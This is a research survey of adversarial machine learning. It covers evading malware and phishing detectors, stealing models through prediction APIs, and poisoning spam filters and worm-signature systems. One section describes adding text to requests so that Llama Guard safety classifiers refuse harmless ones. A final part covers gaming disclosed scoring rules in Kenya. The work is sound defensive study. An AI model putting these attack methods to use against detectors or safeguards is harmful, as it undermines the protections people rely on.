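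An attacker with full knowledge got almost every malicious file past a linear detector by adding five to ten keywords, when the threshold was set to flag 0.5% of harmless files. An attacker using the surrogate was only slightly less successful. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels gave similar results, so the attacker hardly needed to query the target.

The test favoured the attacker in one respect, because his 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training files. A real attacker can guess what kinds of files to collect. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, points out that a system for recognising malicious PDFs was obviously trained on malicious and harmless PDFs. But he can't be sure that his collection resembles the defender's.

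Even when an attacker has full knowledge of the classifier, Biggio and colleagues advise going well past the threshold, because the defender can catch a file that barely crosses it by moving the threshold slightly. Their attacker lowers the score as far as the permitted changes allow. An attacker with a surrogate has another reason to do this, since the surrogate's scores may be wrong. If they can be off by up to 0.1, a file that the surrogate scores 0.3 below the threshold will still pass, but one it scores 0.05 below may not.

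In the first attack, neural networks were much harder to evade than the linear detectors because the attack relied on the gradient of the classifier's score. The networks gave almost the same score to many clearly malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the attacker had no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues then changed the attack so that it also made each file more like known harmless files, and it succeeded much more often.

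### Which missing knowledge hurts most

In a 2014 study of PDF malware, *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov distinguished between knowing a detector's features, its training set and its type of model. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018), Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues made finer distinctions and also varied which parts of the input the attacker could change. One of their targets was a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They made 100 attacks in each condition and compared success on the attacker's own model with success on the target.

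| What the attacker lacks | Success on his own model | Success on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| The outer edge of every image (two widths) | 67% and 86% | 3% and 7% |
| One of the network's layers | 99% | 10% |
| The right number of neurons in a layer | 82% | 20% |
| 30% of the training images | 93% | 18% |
| 20% of the training images, which he replaces with similar ones | 96% | 19% |

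A single gap in the attacker's knowledge cut his success rate from 80% to 20% or less. His attacks usually worked on his own model, so he had no warning that they would usually fail against the real classifier. The attacker with one layer missing would have expected to succeed 99% of the time but succeeded only 10% of the time.

These attacks transferred much less well than the ones on PDF detectors, probably in part because this method stops as soon as the attacker's model changes its answer. The image is then just across that model's boundary, but the target's boundary may be elsewhere. Biggio and colleagues continued past that point. The quality of the attacker's model also matters. Suciu and colleagues mention earlier work with the same method in which more than 80% of attacks transferred, and they attribute the difference to how that team chose extra training images, which gave it a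 closer copy of the target.

Suciu and colleagues also tested Drebin, a linear detector of malicious Android apps. There the attacker planted apps in the training data so that the detector would later pass one particular malicious app, a causative attack in the terms of Barreno and colleagues. They simulated 1,717 attacks in each condition:

| What the attacker knows | Success |
|---|---|
| Everything | 50% |
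| Everything except the model's exact settings | 35% |
| Everything except the training algorithm | 33% |
| Everything, but only 10% of the training apps | 27% |
| Everything, but only 60% of the features | 12% |
| Everything, but only 20% of the features | 3% |

Hiding features helped the defender most in this test. A classifier's owner can hide some features, for example by combining facts about the app's code, which the app's author can see, with a private reputation score. The three experiments in which the attacker could change only about 40% of the features also had lower success rates than the comparable attacks without that limit, so a defender benefits from features that attackers can't easily alter.

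The same kind of attack on an image classifier gave a different result. It succeeded 70% of the time with full knowledge and 62% to 71% when the attacker lacked some of the features, the exact network or part of the training data. So how much secrecy helped depended on both the attack and the target, and neither table supports a general rule about which facts to hide.

In one of these image tests, an attacker who could alter only three quarters of each image succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 70% for an attacker who could alter all of it. The proof that extra information or freedom cannot hurt an attacker still holds, because it concerns the best possible attack. The less restricted attacker could have left a quarter of each image alone, so 70% was not the most he could have achieved. A "full knowledge" result in a paper therefore shows only how well one particular method worked with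 that knowledge.

Knowledge may also reduce how much an attacker has to change, rather than increase how often he succeeds. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, ranks five attackers by how much they know. It predicts that those who know more will need fewer changes to their apps, because they can estimate the detector more reliably.

### Evading a detector without seeing its score

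Xu and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade PDF malware detectors by making random changes to a file and keeping the versions with the best scores. They suggested that hiding the score would stop this attack. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) looked for an attack that would work with the score hidden.

Their attacker wants to email a malicious PDF. He can send versions to his own account and see whether the server accepts them. He has a tool that randomly inserts, deletes or replaces objects in the file, and a sandbox (an isolated computer) where he can check that the malware still works. He knows nothing about the detector's features, model or training data.

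Random changes eventually make the detector accept the file, but they usually break the malware first. The attacker can measure how close he is to succeeding by counting the changes between these two events. For one of the files, the malware broke after 42 changes on average and the detector accepted the file after 60, a gap of 18. If a particular sequence broke the malware after 45 changes and got the file accepted after 55, the gap would be only 10, so that sequence would be a better one to build on. The attacker tries 20 sequences, continues from points along the best ones, and repeats until the detector accepts a version in which the malware still works.

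The attacker uses the gap between the two counts in place of the missing score. A broken file rarely starts working again by chance, and Dang and colleagues assume that an accepted file likewise stays accepted. The attacker can therefore find both counts by binary search, without testing every version in the sequence.

This attack got all 500 malicious files past both detectors tested, PDFRATE and Hidost. Against Hidost, it took about five minutes per file on average. Making random changes and testing every version took 6.7 hours.

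Dang and colleagues then made the detectors stricter by lowering their thresholds, and allowed at most 2,500 queries per file. They compared their attack with the one by Xu and colleagues, which sees scores:

| Detector | Usual threshold | Stricter threshold | Success with labels only | Success with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDFRATE | 0.5 | 0.45 | 100% | 100% |
| PDFRATE | 0.5 | 0.35 | 35% | 26% |
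| Hidost | 0 | −0.75 | 62% | 50% |

The attacker with less feedback did better, but the two attacks also differed in other ways. The label-only attack used the sandbox results to choose its direction, while the older attack relied mainly on the detector's score. Dang and colleagues also switched off the part of the older attack that reuses successful changes on other files. An attacker with score access could have run the label-only attack and ignored the scores, so the experiment doesn't show that scores are worthless. But because the label-only attack worked without the score, an owner should not rely on hiding it just because another attack needs it.

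Lowering the threshold protected PDFRATE much more than hiding the score did. Lowering it from 0.45 to 0.35 cut the label-only attacker's success from 100% to 35%. PDFRATE's designers had reported that its accuracy hardly changed between thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, so the lower threshold might not flag many more harmless files. That depends on which files ordinary users send, which the experiment did not measure.

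### When every attacker succeeds

In *Advanced Evasion Attacks and Mitigations on Practical ML-Based Phishing Website Classifiers*, Lei, Chen and colleagues (2020) attacked Google's filter for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The filter ran in the user's browser and was a logistic regression with 2,130 rules and a threshold of 0.5. It was the same kind of model as the toy spam filter, but much larger.

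The filter ran on users' computers, so anyone could inspect it. Google had protected the features with SHA-256, a function that turns text into a number that is impractical to convert back. But an attacker can guess a word, apply the same function and check whether the numbers match. Lei and colleagues recovered features the filter used by testing text and links from 18,000 websites, along with more than 2.5 million web addresses.

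They then compared three attackers. All three had to keep the page looking and working as before, and could query the filter as often as they liked.

- The white-box attacker knew the rules and their weights. At each step he removed or added whatever lowered the score most.
- The grey-box attacker knew the rules but not the weights, so he tried changes and watched the score.
- The black-box attacker saw only the score. He altered parts of the page, then added invisible elements copied from legitimate websites, and undid his additions if the score didn't fall.

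Some of the changes were very simple, such as putting an invisible character in the middle of a word. The word looks the same on screen, but the extra character can stop the filter from recognising it.

All three attackers succeeded every time and took less than a second per page on average, so the success rate can't show how much the extra knowledge helped. The black-box attacker's success is not surprising, since he still saw the scores of a logistic regression. Up to 81.25% of the pages that fooled Google's filter also fooled a commercial filter that gives no score.

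The grey-box case is realistic because some of an attacker's knowledge goes out of date faster than the rest. Lei and colleagues report that Google retrained the filter daily and sent out new weights. An attacker who knew the rules could keep using them after his copy of the weights was out of date.

### Stealing models from prediction services

Companies such as Amazon and BigML let customers train a model on the company's computers and send it queries for a small fee. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts on both services, then tried to copy them using only the queries available to ordinary customers. They copied one Amazon model with 650 queries in 70 seconds, for seven cents, and another with 1,485 queries for 15 cents. On BigML, they copied a decision tree for credit decisions with 1,150 queries in about ten minutes. Each copy agreed with the original on every input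 they tested.

The services made this easier by accepting queries with some features left blank. In a decision tree, a blank query stops at the first question. The attacker fills in one feature at a time until the answer changes, which tells him which feature the first question is about. He then does the same for the next question. For a large tree trained on tax data, this cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

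Tramèr and colleagues then hid the scores and tried to build close copies from labels alone. The most efficient method for the simpler models was to train a rough copy, find the inputs it classified with the least confidence, get the target's labels for those inputs, and train again.

| Target | Average queries with labels only | Agreement with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with two classes | 827 | over 99% |
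| Logistic regression with more than two classes | 26,000 | over 99.9% |
| Neural network | 108,200 | 99.2% on ordinary test data |

For the models in the middle row, hiding the scores meant the attack needed about 100 times as many queries. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per query, 26,000 queries would cost $2.60, and the 108,200 queries needed for a neural network would cost about $11. The fee alone would not deter someone trying to evade a fraud detector.

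Rounding the scores weakened some of these attacks but was less effective against a later method for copying neural networks. In *ES Attack* (2020), rounding to two decimals did not reduce the success of any attack tested, and the accuracy of the best copies rose by 0.55% on average. Rounding to one decimal weakened the attack, but it still succeeded.

An attacker who only wants to evade a classifier often needs only a less exact copy of it. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Papernot and colleagues in which the copies agreed with the target only about 80% of the time, yet attacks that fooled the copies were highly likely to fool the target too. Attacks succeed less often when the attacker wants one particular wrong label out of many. Ilyas and colleagues cite a test on a commercial image service in which only 18% of such attacks transferred from the copy to the service, although the attacker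 had prepared them without querying the service. A spam filter has only two labels, so any wrong label is the one the attacker wants.

### Knowing about the defence

An attacker may know the classifier well but not know what defence its owner has added. A defence tested only against attacks that don't account for it can look far stronger than it is, much as Biggio and colleagues' neural networks looked robust against the first attack.

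In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested nine recent image-classifier defences whose designers claimed they withstood white-box attacks. Seven worked by making the gradient useless to the attacker, for example by adding randomness or steps with no usable slope. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

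Designers responded by attacking their own defences before publishing them, but this was often not enough. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) broke thirteen defences whose designers had already tried to test them this way. Nasr and colleagues reported in October 2025 that most of the published language-model defences they re-tested also failed against attacks adapted to them.

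The phishing study includes a smaller example of how knowledge of a defence changes the attack. Lei and colleagues proposed comparing each new page with phishing pages that the filter had recently caught. Their first version divided the number of elements two pages shared by the total number of distinct elements across them. An attacker who knew this could add invisible elements to make his page seem new. If the original had 40 elements and he added 160, the similarity would fall to 40/200, or 20%.

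The improved version, Pelican, instead measures how much of the old page survives in the new one. Here the result is 40 out of 40, so the additions no longer help. Pelican caught all 915 altered pages in the researchers' test, but those pages came from the three attacks on Google's filter, which were not designed to fool Pelican. An attacker who knew about Pelican would try to rewrite the original elements without changing how the page looks. Lei and colleagues think this would be difficult.

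Suciu and colleagues designed their training-data attack to get past a defence that removes any training example that noticeably lowers the classifier's accuracy. The attack therefore uses many examples that each do little damage. On the malware detector, the standard version of the defence undid none of the successful attacks they checked, and a version adapted to targeted attacks undid 15%.

### Queries with no risk of being caught

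Lei and colleagues assume that the attacker can send unlimited queries, because a limit would also restrict ordinary users. That is reasonable for a filter on the attacker's own computer, where nobody else sees his tests, but much less so for a mail server. Dang and colleagues expect a server to block an attacker after a limited number of attempts, so they tried to send the detector few queries, but they had to choose the limit of 2,500 themselves.

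In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, Amazon's service took about a tenth of a second to answer each query. At that speed, an attacker sending queries one after another would need about 19 minutes for the 11,550 queries of the median image attack with full scores, and a little over three days for the 2.7 million queries of the label-only attack. Nearly all of those 2.7 million queries would be slight variations on the same picture.

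A defender who looks for such variations can interrupt the attack before it finishes. Lei and colleagues propose a system in which Pelican checks a page before the main classifier does. Once the classifier has caught one version of a phishing page, Pelican should flag the next version without letting the classifier score it, so the attacker can no longer tell whether his latest change helped. None of these experiments penalized the attacker for being noticed, so they could not measure one advantage of hiding scores. An attacker who needs 200 times as many queries gives the defender 200 times as many chances to notice him.

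## Laboratory experiments that force false positives

In the evasion experiments, the attacker wanted something harmful to pass. Researchers have much less often tested the opposite aim, getting something harmless flagged.

### What a false alarm is worth

Some attackers want to block a particular message. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block competing bids. Other attackers want to cause so many false alarms that the filter's owner can't cope with them or stops trusting the filter.

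Suppose a filter handles a million harmless messages and 1,000 harmful ones a day, and catches 950 of the harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags 500 harmless messages. If an attack raises the rate to 1%, it flags 10,000 harmless messages. The share of flagged messages that are harmful then falls from about two in three to about one in twelve. If staff spend two minutes checking each flagged message, the number of people needed rises from six to 46.

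The owner can get back to 500 by raising the threshold, but this lets more harmful messages through. With invented scores, it might go like this:

| Situation | Threshold | Harmless messages blocked | Harmful messages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.90 | 500 | 50 |
| During the attack | 0.90 | 10,000 | 50 |
| After the owner raises the threshold | 0.99 | 500 | 300 |
| With the filter switched off | none | 0 | 1,000 |

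The extra 250 are the harmful messages that score between 0.90 and 0.99. A spammer whose messages score 0.95 now gets them through unchanged. They keep getting through after he stops the attack, because the threshold stays at 0.99 until the owner lowers it. The damage depends on how many harmful messages score in that range, so the damage is small if nearly all harmful messages score above 0.99.

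### How an attacker can teach a filter to block good mail

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. It gives each word a score between 0 and 1, based on past mail:

word score = (share of spam with the word) / (share of spam with the word + share of legitimate mail with the word).

A word that appears in 1% of spam and 4% of legitimate mail scores 0.2. SpamBayes adjusts the scores of words it has rarely seen towards a preset value. It then selects up to 150 words with the most extreme scores and combines their scores into a message score, using a statistical test of how strongly they indicate spam or legitimate mail. By default, it labels a message legitimate if the score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Some email programs move unsure messages to a separate folder, so Nelson and colleagues treat an "unsure" label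 on legitimate mail as nearly as bad as a "spam" label.

The experiments assume that an organisation regularly retrains its spam filter on the mail it receives. The attacker sends emails that the filter correctly learns as spam. He chooses their words but has little control over their headers, and he can't get them labelled as legitimate.

Suppose the training mail contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a supplier's name appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and in no spam. Before the adjustment for rare words, the name scores 0. The attacker then sends 101 emails containing it, which make up 1% of the enlarged training set. The name now appears in 2% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.83. The same attack would raise the more common word from 0.2 to only 0.43. Rare words are the easiest to corrupt, which helps an attacker who wants to block mail about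 a particular firm or product.

### Blocking mail in general

An attacker who knows only the victim's language can put a whole dictionary into each email. Nelson and colleagues tried this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and with the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They also simulated an ideal attack that used every possible word. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues give results for inboxes of about 1,000 messages, with attack emails making up 1% of the training mail:

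| Words in the attack emails | Legitimate mail labelled spam | Legitimate mail labelled unsure |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 2.5% |
| English dictionary | 12% | 23% |
| Usenet words | 24% | 29% |
| Every possible word | 83% | 12% |

In the 2008 experiments with 10,000 messages, the Usenet attack caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate mail at the same 1% level. The Usenet list did more damage than the longer dictionary because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real email. Even rough knowledge of how the victims write helped the attacker.

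These attacks are larger than the figure of 1% suggests. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail combined. An administrator who checked message lengths might notice them.

### Blocking one message

In the focused attack, the attacker wants to block a single message, so he fills his emails with words he expects it to contain. A contractor could guess the names of a competitor's company, products and staff, and bids may follow a common template. The researchers varied the attacker's knowledge by letting him guess each word of the target message with a fixed probability. Barreno and colleagues report the results for 35 attacks, again with attack emails making up 1% of the training mail:

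| Share of the target's words guessed | Target labelled spam | Target labelled unsure | Target labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 22% | 78% |
| 30% | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| 50% | 23% | 71% | 6% |
| 90% | 79% | 21% | 0% |
| 100% | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Guessing 30% of the words was enough to misclassify 70% of the targets. Partial knowledge works because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly. The attacker had to know much more to get most targets labelled spam rather than unsure.

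The exact percentages are less certain than the trend. In the 2008 experiments, which used inboxes of 5,000 messages and 20 targets, an attacker who guessed half the words and sent 100 emails made the filter misclassify the target only 32% of the time. With 300 emails (about 6% of the inbox, although the paper prints 16%), an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the label of 60% of the targets.

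The attacker in these experiments never sees a score or learns a threshold. He relies on what he knows about the victim's mail, so keeping every detail of the classifier secret would not stop him. But a company that publishes its bid template might help him a lot.

Knowledge of the target also makes the attack harder to notice. Nelson and colleagues show that adding a word to an attack email doesn't lower the scores of the other words, so an attacker who knows nothing should include as many words as he can. If he could include every word, he would block nearly all legitimate mail, including his target. An attacker who knows the target message can block it with much shorter emails and leave most other mail alone, which gives the victim less reason to suspect an attack.

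### Two defences

The first defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new email before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the email, and rejects the email if it causes substantially more errors on messages whose labels are known. In the 2010 tests, this caught every dictionary email. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail and made training roughly a hundred times slower. With no attack under way, the filter correctly labelled 95% of legitimate mail, down from 97% without the defence, and 87% of spam, up from 80%.

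The defence worked poorly against the focused attack. It removed 7% of the attack emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the words in the target email, and 25% when he knew them all. An attacker who knew at least half the words still got about 80% of his targets misclassified. This is probably because the attack affects how one future message is classified, and that message may look nothing like the messages used for testing.

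The second defence lets the thresholds adapt. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when the old thresholds no longer separate them. Nelson and colleagues trained a filter on half the mail, scored the other half, and calculated for each possible threshold t

g(t) = (spam scoring below t) / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t).

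As t rises, g rises from 0 to 1. One version sets the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper one where g is 0.95. Legitimate messages then make up only 5% of the mail on the wrong side of the upper threshold.

With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam, however strong the attack, and labelled only a moderate amount unsure. But it labelled almost all spam unsure, even when attack emails were only 1% of the training mail. The defence automated what the owner of the invented filter did by hand, and it had the same drawback. Users have to search a folder full of spam for their missing mail, which helps a spammer who wants them to see his advertisements.

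### Worm signatures that block normal traffic

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. For each new worm, some defences learn a signature, a pattern of bytes that a filter can recognise and block. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker can make such a system block legitimate traffic on the network it protects.

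Barreno and colleagues describe how the attack works on Autograph, a system that looks for computers that behave as if infected and then learns signatures from their traffic. The attacker's computer scans the network, as a worm would, until Autograph treats it as infected. The computer then sends traffic that resembles ordinary requests to some service. Autograph learns to block such requests, including those from legitimate users, who lose access to the service.

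Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, argue that testing each new signature on a stored sample of normal traffic fails as a defense if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. From their analysis and experiments with two other signature learners, Polygraph and Hamsa, they found that two improved attacks would block between 10% and 100% of requests to the websites of CNN, Amazon and Google.

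*Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes an attack that leaves Polygraph's Bayesian learner with no good threshold. The learner sets each byte pattern's weight to its frequency in worm samples divided by its frequency in normal traffic. It then multiplies the weights of the patterns it finds and flags anything whose product is above a threshold.

Suppose a worm's author takes ten patterns that occur together in one type of legitimate request, which makes up 5% of normal traffic, and puts a random three of them into each copy of the worm. Each pattern then appears in 30% of worm samples, so its weight is 30/5 = 6. A legitimate request with all ten patterns scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. If the bytes the worm needs appear in one in 10,000 normal samples, they contribute a factor of 10,000. A copy of the worm then scores 10,000 × 6³, or about 2.2 million, which is about 1/28 of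 the legitimate request's score.

Any threshold low enough to catch the worm now blocks those requests as well. Polygraph sets its threshold so that it flags no more than a chosen share of normal traffic. It misses every copy of the worm if that share is below 5%, and blocks the legitimate requests if it is higher. Collecting more samples of the worm doesn't help.

The attacker can't see the normal traffic that Polygraph learns from, so he has to estimate how common his borrowed patterns are. He has some room for error, because with these numbers the attack works as long as each pattern appears in less than about 8% of normal traffic. He can also send traffic with unusual patterns long before the attack, to better predict how common they will be. Newsome and colleagues evaluated this attack by calculation, not on a live network.

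### Refusals by safety classifiers

Many language-model services use a safety classifier, often a second language model, to refuse user requests that seem dangerous. Many papers, including surveys, cover ways to evade these classifiers, known as jailbreaking. Far fewer cover attacks that make the classifiers refuse harmless requests. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) cites only one study when describing these attacks.

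Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested such an attack on several models, including three versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier whose parameters are public. The attacker adds a short piece of text to a victim's requests, for example by tampering with a template that the victim's software uses. He wants the classifier to refuse everything the victim asks, whether about mathematics, programming or anything else. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the target refused, with the added text always at the end:

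| What the attacker can use | Target | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| The target's parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| Queries to the target | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| Text developed on Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | 65.8% |
| Text developed on Llama Guard 3 | The first Llama Guard | 27.8% |
| Queries to the target | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| Text developed on Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

Knowing more about the classifier helps attackers force false positives, much as it helps them evade detection. On Llama Guard 3, attackers who could only query the model had a success rate 18 percentage points lower than those who had its parameters, averaged across three positions for the added text. The real difference may be larger, because the query-only attackers chose from words that were common in the full-knowledge attacks. Attacks built on a surrogate model worked best when the surrogate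 was closely related to the target.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it reasons better, but they didn't test this explanation. Newer models were not always safer. Across seven versions of the full-knowledge attack, the average success rate rose from 76% on the first Llama Guard to 93% on the third. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

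The attacker still has to get his text into somebody else's requests, just as the competitor had to get "free" into the firm's newsletter. Someone who can tamper with the victim's software could often do worse. Zhang and colleagues reply that a stream of refusals is less noticeable than shutting the software down. But a victim who inspects the template can remove the text.

They also tried two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks. Both made the attack less successful but left the classifier catching less than 30% of harmful requests and refusing more than 10% of harmless ones, even with no attack. At that false positive rate, a filter that receives a million harmless messages a day would block over 100,000 of them, ten times as many as the attack in the first example.

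## How people respond when a scoring rule is disclosed

The laboratory attackers were mostly programs that tried every change their designers allowed. People applying for a loan or a benefit may not understand how they are scored, may not think it worth changing their behaviour, or may guess wrongly about what counts. The effect of publishing a rule therefore has to be measured by observing real applicants. A randomised experiment in Kenya did this with a score researchers designed for the purpose, and Colombia provides a natural experiment with a real poverty score.

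### An app that paid for the right phone habits

Many lenders in Kenya choose borrowers based on data about how applicants use their phones. In 2018, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) retells a news story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards over several months to work out one such lender's secret rule. He then took $30,000 in a day and vanished.

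Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans themselves, so they built an app that scored people and paid them according to the score. In Nairobi, 1,557 people installed it. The app recorded over 1,000 features of how they used their phones, such as the number of calls they made and how often they charged the battery, and each Wednesday it offered them a new challenge that ran until the following Tuesday. There were three types of week:

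- In control weeks, people received a fixed payment however they used their phones.
- In simple weeks, the app paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers drew the behaviour and the rate at random, and some of the rates were negative.
- In complex weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner or an intelligent person.

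In the complex weeks, which ended in January 2020, the experiment randomized which characteristic the app tried to guess, whether it used a standard rule or one designed to withstand gaming, and whether the user could see the rule. Users who couldn't see it were told only the goal and the reward. The others saw a formula, such as 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, plus 5 for every 10 calls made. They also got a calculator with sliders that showed what different numbers of calls and texts would earn. Users who had seen the formula for a characteristic were never later given the same challenge with the formula hidden.

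In this experiment, the payment rose steadily with the score, between a floor of 50 shillings and a cap of 1,000, so an extra call was worth the same to nearly everybody. The theory of cut-offs predicts that with a pass mark, only people close to it have a reason to change their score. The results therefore show how people respond to learning the weights of a rule, not to learning a threshold.

The experiment also did not need to separate gaming from honest improvement. Making more calls for a week does not make anyone a high earner, so any change people made to win the reward was gaming.

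### What each behaviour costs to fake

The simple weeks let the researchers estimate how hard each behaviour is to fake. They assumed that moving a behaviour by d from its natural level takes effort worth ½cd², where c is a number to be estimated for each behaviour. The first extra call then takes little effort, and each further one takes more. If the app pays β for each unit of the behaviour, a person who changes it by d gains

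βd − ½cd².

This is largest when d = β/c. People therefore change a behaviour more if it pays better, and less if it is harder to fake. The researchers could work out c by paying different people different rates and measuring how much their behaviour changed.

| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents) | Extra actions if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 27 |
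| Call made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different person who texts you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are easy to fake because they are cheap to send. Receiving a text is almost as easy as sending one, presumably because friends will reply if asked. Features that depend on a pattern, such as daily variation in the number of texts, were much harder to manipulate than simple counts.

People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as people at the 10th. People who called themselves good with technology found it only 9% easier than the rest, so most of the difference came from something the baseline survey didn't capture.

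With several behaviours at once, c becomes a matrix C, because faking one behaviour can make another easier or harder. Someone who leaves more missed calls may also send more texts to ask people to ring back. If x is a person's natural behaviour and β is the list of weights in the rule, the model predicts that they will change to

x* = x + C⁻¹β.

The effects of one behaviour on another were too small or too noisy to estimate well, so the researchers set them to zero. Each behaviour then moves by its own weight divided by its own c, as in the table. The researchers also checked the assumption about effort and found that behaviour changed roughly in line with the size of the reward, although people seemed to respond less to penalties.

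### A rule trained to allow for gaming

The standard rule in the experiment came from LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum of features to past data and drops features that add little. It chooses its weights as if people would go on behaving as they did in the control weeks. The robust rule uses the same data, but chooses the baseline α and the weights β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²,

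where y is what the person ought to be paid. The weights appear twice because they determine both the score and how people will change their behaviour to raise it.

Gaming makes scores less accurate because people differ in how much they fake. If everyone faked by the same amount, all scores would rise equally, and the designer could cancel the rise by lowering the baseline. But someone with gaming ability γ moves a behaviour with weight β by γβ/c, which adds γβ²/c to their score. The designer can't tell from the score whether it is high because of the person's income or because of their γ. Since the false part of the score depends on β², halving the weight cuts that part to a quarter while keeping half of the feature's real contribution.

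In a simulation in the draft, the average squared error rises from 0.25 on the training data to about 4,200 once people respond to the disclosed rule. One feature has a weight of 3 and is easy to fake. The difficulty of faking it, c, is 1 for half the people and 0.1 for the others. The first group raises the feature by 3, which adds 9 to their scores, and the second raises it by 30, which adds 90.

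Retraining on the new behaviour, as many companies do, doesn't solve the problem here. The second version of the rule puts almost no weight on the first feature, so people game the other features instead and the error is about 1,500. The first feature is then informative again, so the third version returns to the original weights. After a thousand rounds, the rule still alternates between better and worse versions, and both are far worse than the robust rule, whose error is about 7. This case was chosen to make gaming matter a lot, but it shows why a rule that always looks accurate on last month's data can fail every month.

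The rules in Kenya had at most three features, so that people could read them on a small screen. For income, they looked like this:

| Behaviour | Standard weight | Robust weight |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received between 6pm and 10pm | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The weights are in cents per action. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to fake, and cuts the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters. According to the model, a typical person would send 11 fewer texts under the standard rule and gain about 4.5 cents from it. They would send three fewer under the robust rule and gain about a third of a cent.

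A designer could also drop every feature that looks easy to fake, but in the researchers' simulations this discarded useful information and sometimes left no features in the rule. A designer may not need a field experiment to estimate how hard each behaviour is to change. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given payment. The guesses were only loosely related to the experimental measurements (a correlation of 0.30). Even so, in simulations for income, a rule trained on the guesses achieved about four fifths of the improvement that the measurements gave, though for intelligence it achieved none.

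### What disclosure did to the errors

People who couldn't see the formula mostly guessed wrong. High earners in the sample tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. When the app offered to pay people for looking like high earners without telling them how, they made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts on average, though both changes could be due to chance. Across all the challenges with a hidden formula, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4% when people could see the formula.

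The researchers measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the typical gap between what the app paid a person and what it should have paid. Pooled over all the characteristics, the errors were:

| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if nobody changed their behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Model's forecast for a disclosed rule | $7.78 | $4.02 |

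Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points), so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 34%. For the robust rule, Björkegren and colleagues report an increase of 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points), which gives a range of about 1% to 18%.

The 9.3% increase is for the disclosed robust rule relative to the secret *standard* rule, which is the right comparison for a lender who now uses a secret standard rule and is considering publishing a robust one. Relative to the secret robust rule, the increase is 11.3%. With either baseline, the increase for the robust rule was at most about half that for the standard rule. When both rules were public, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's.

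The forecasts in the last row were close for the robust rule but far too pessimistic for the standard one. The model was better at ranking rules than at predicting how badly a weak rule would perform. This may be enough for choosing a rule, since a designer mainly needs to know which ones to avoid.

### How firm the 23% is

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight have revised their estimates of how much disclosure worsens each rule's performance. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reports 23% for the standard rule and about 8% for the robust rule, while *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reports 17% and 6%. The 23% and 9.3% come from the October 2025 draft, and the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026) repeats the underlying error values unchanged. All of these estimates come from the same experiment and point in the same direction, but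 the size of the effect evidently depends on choices made in the analysis.

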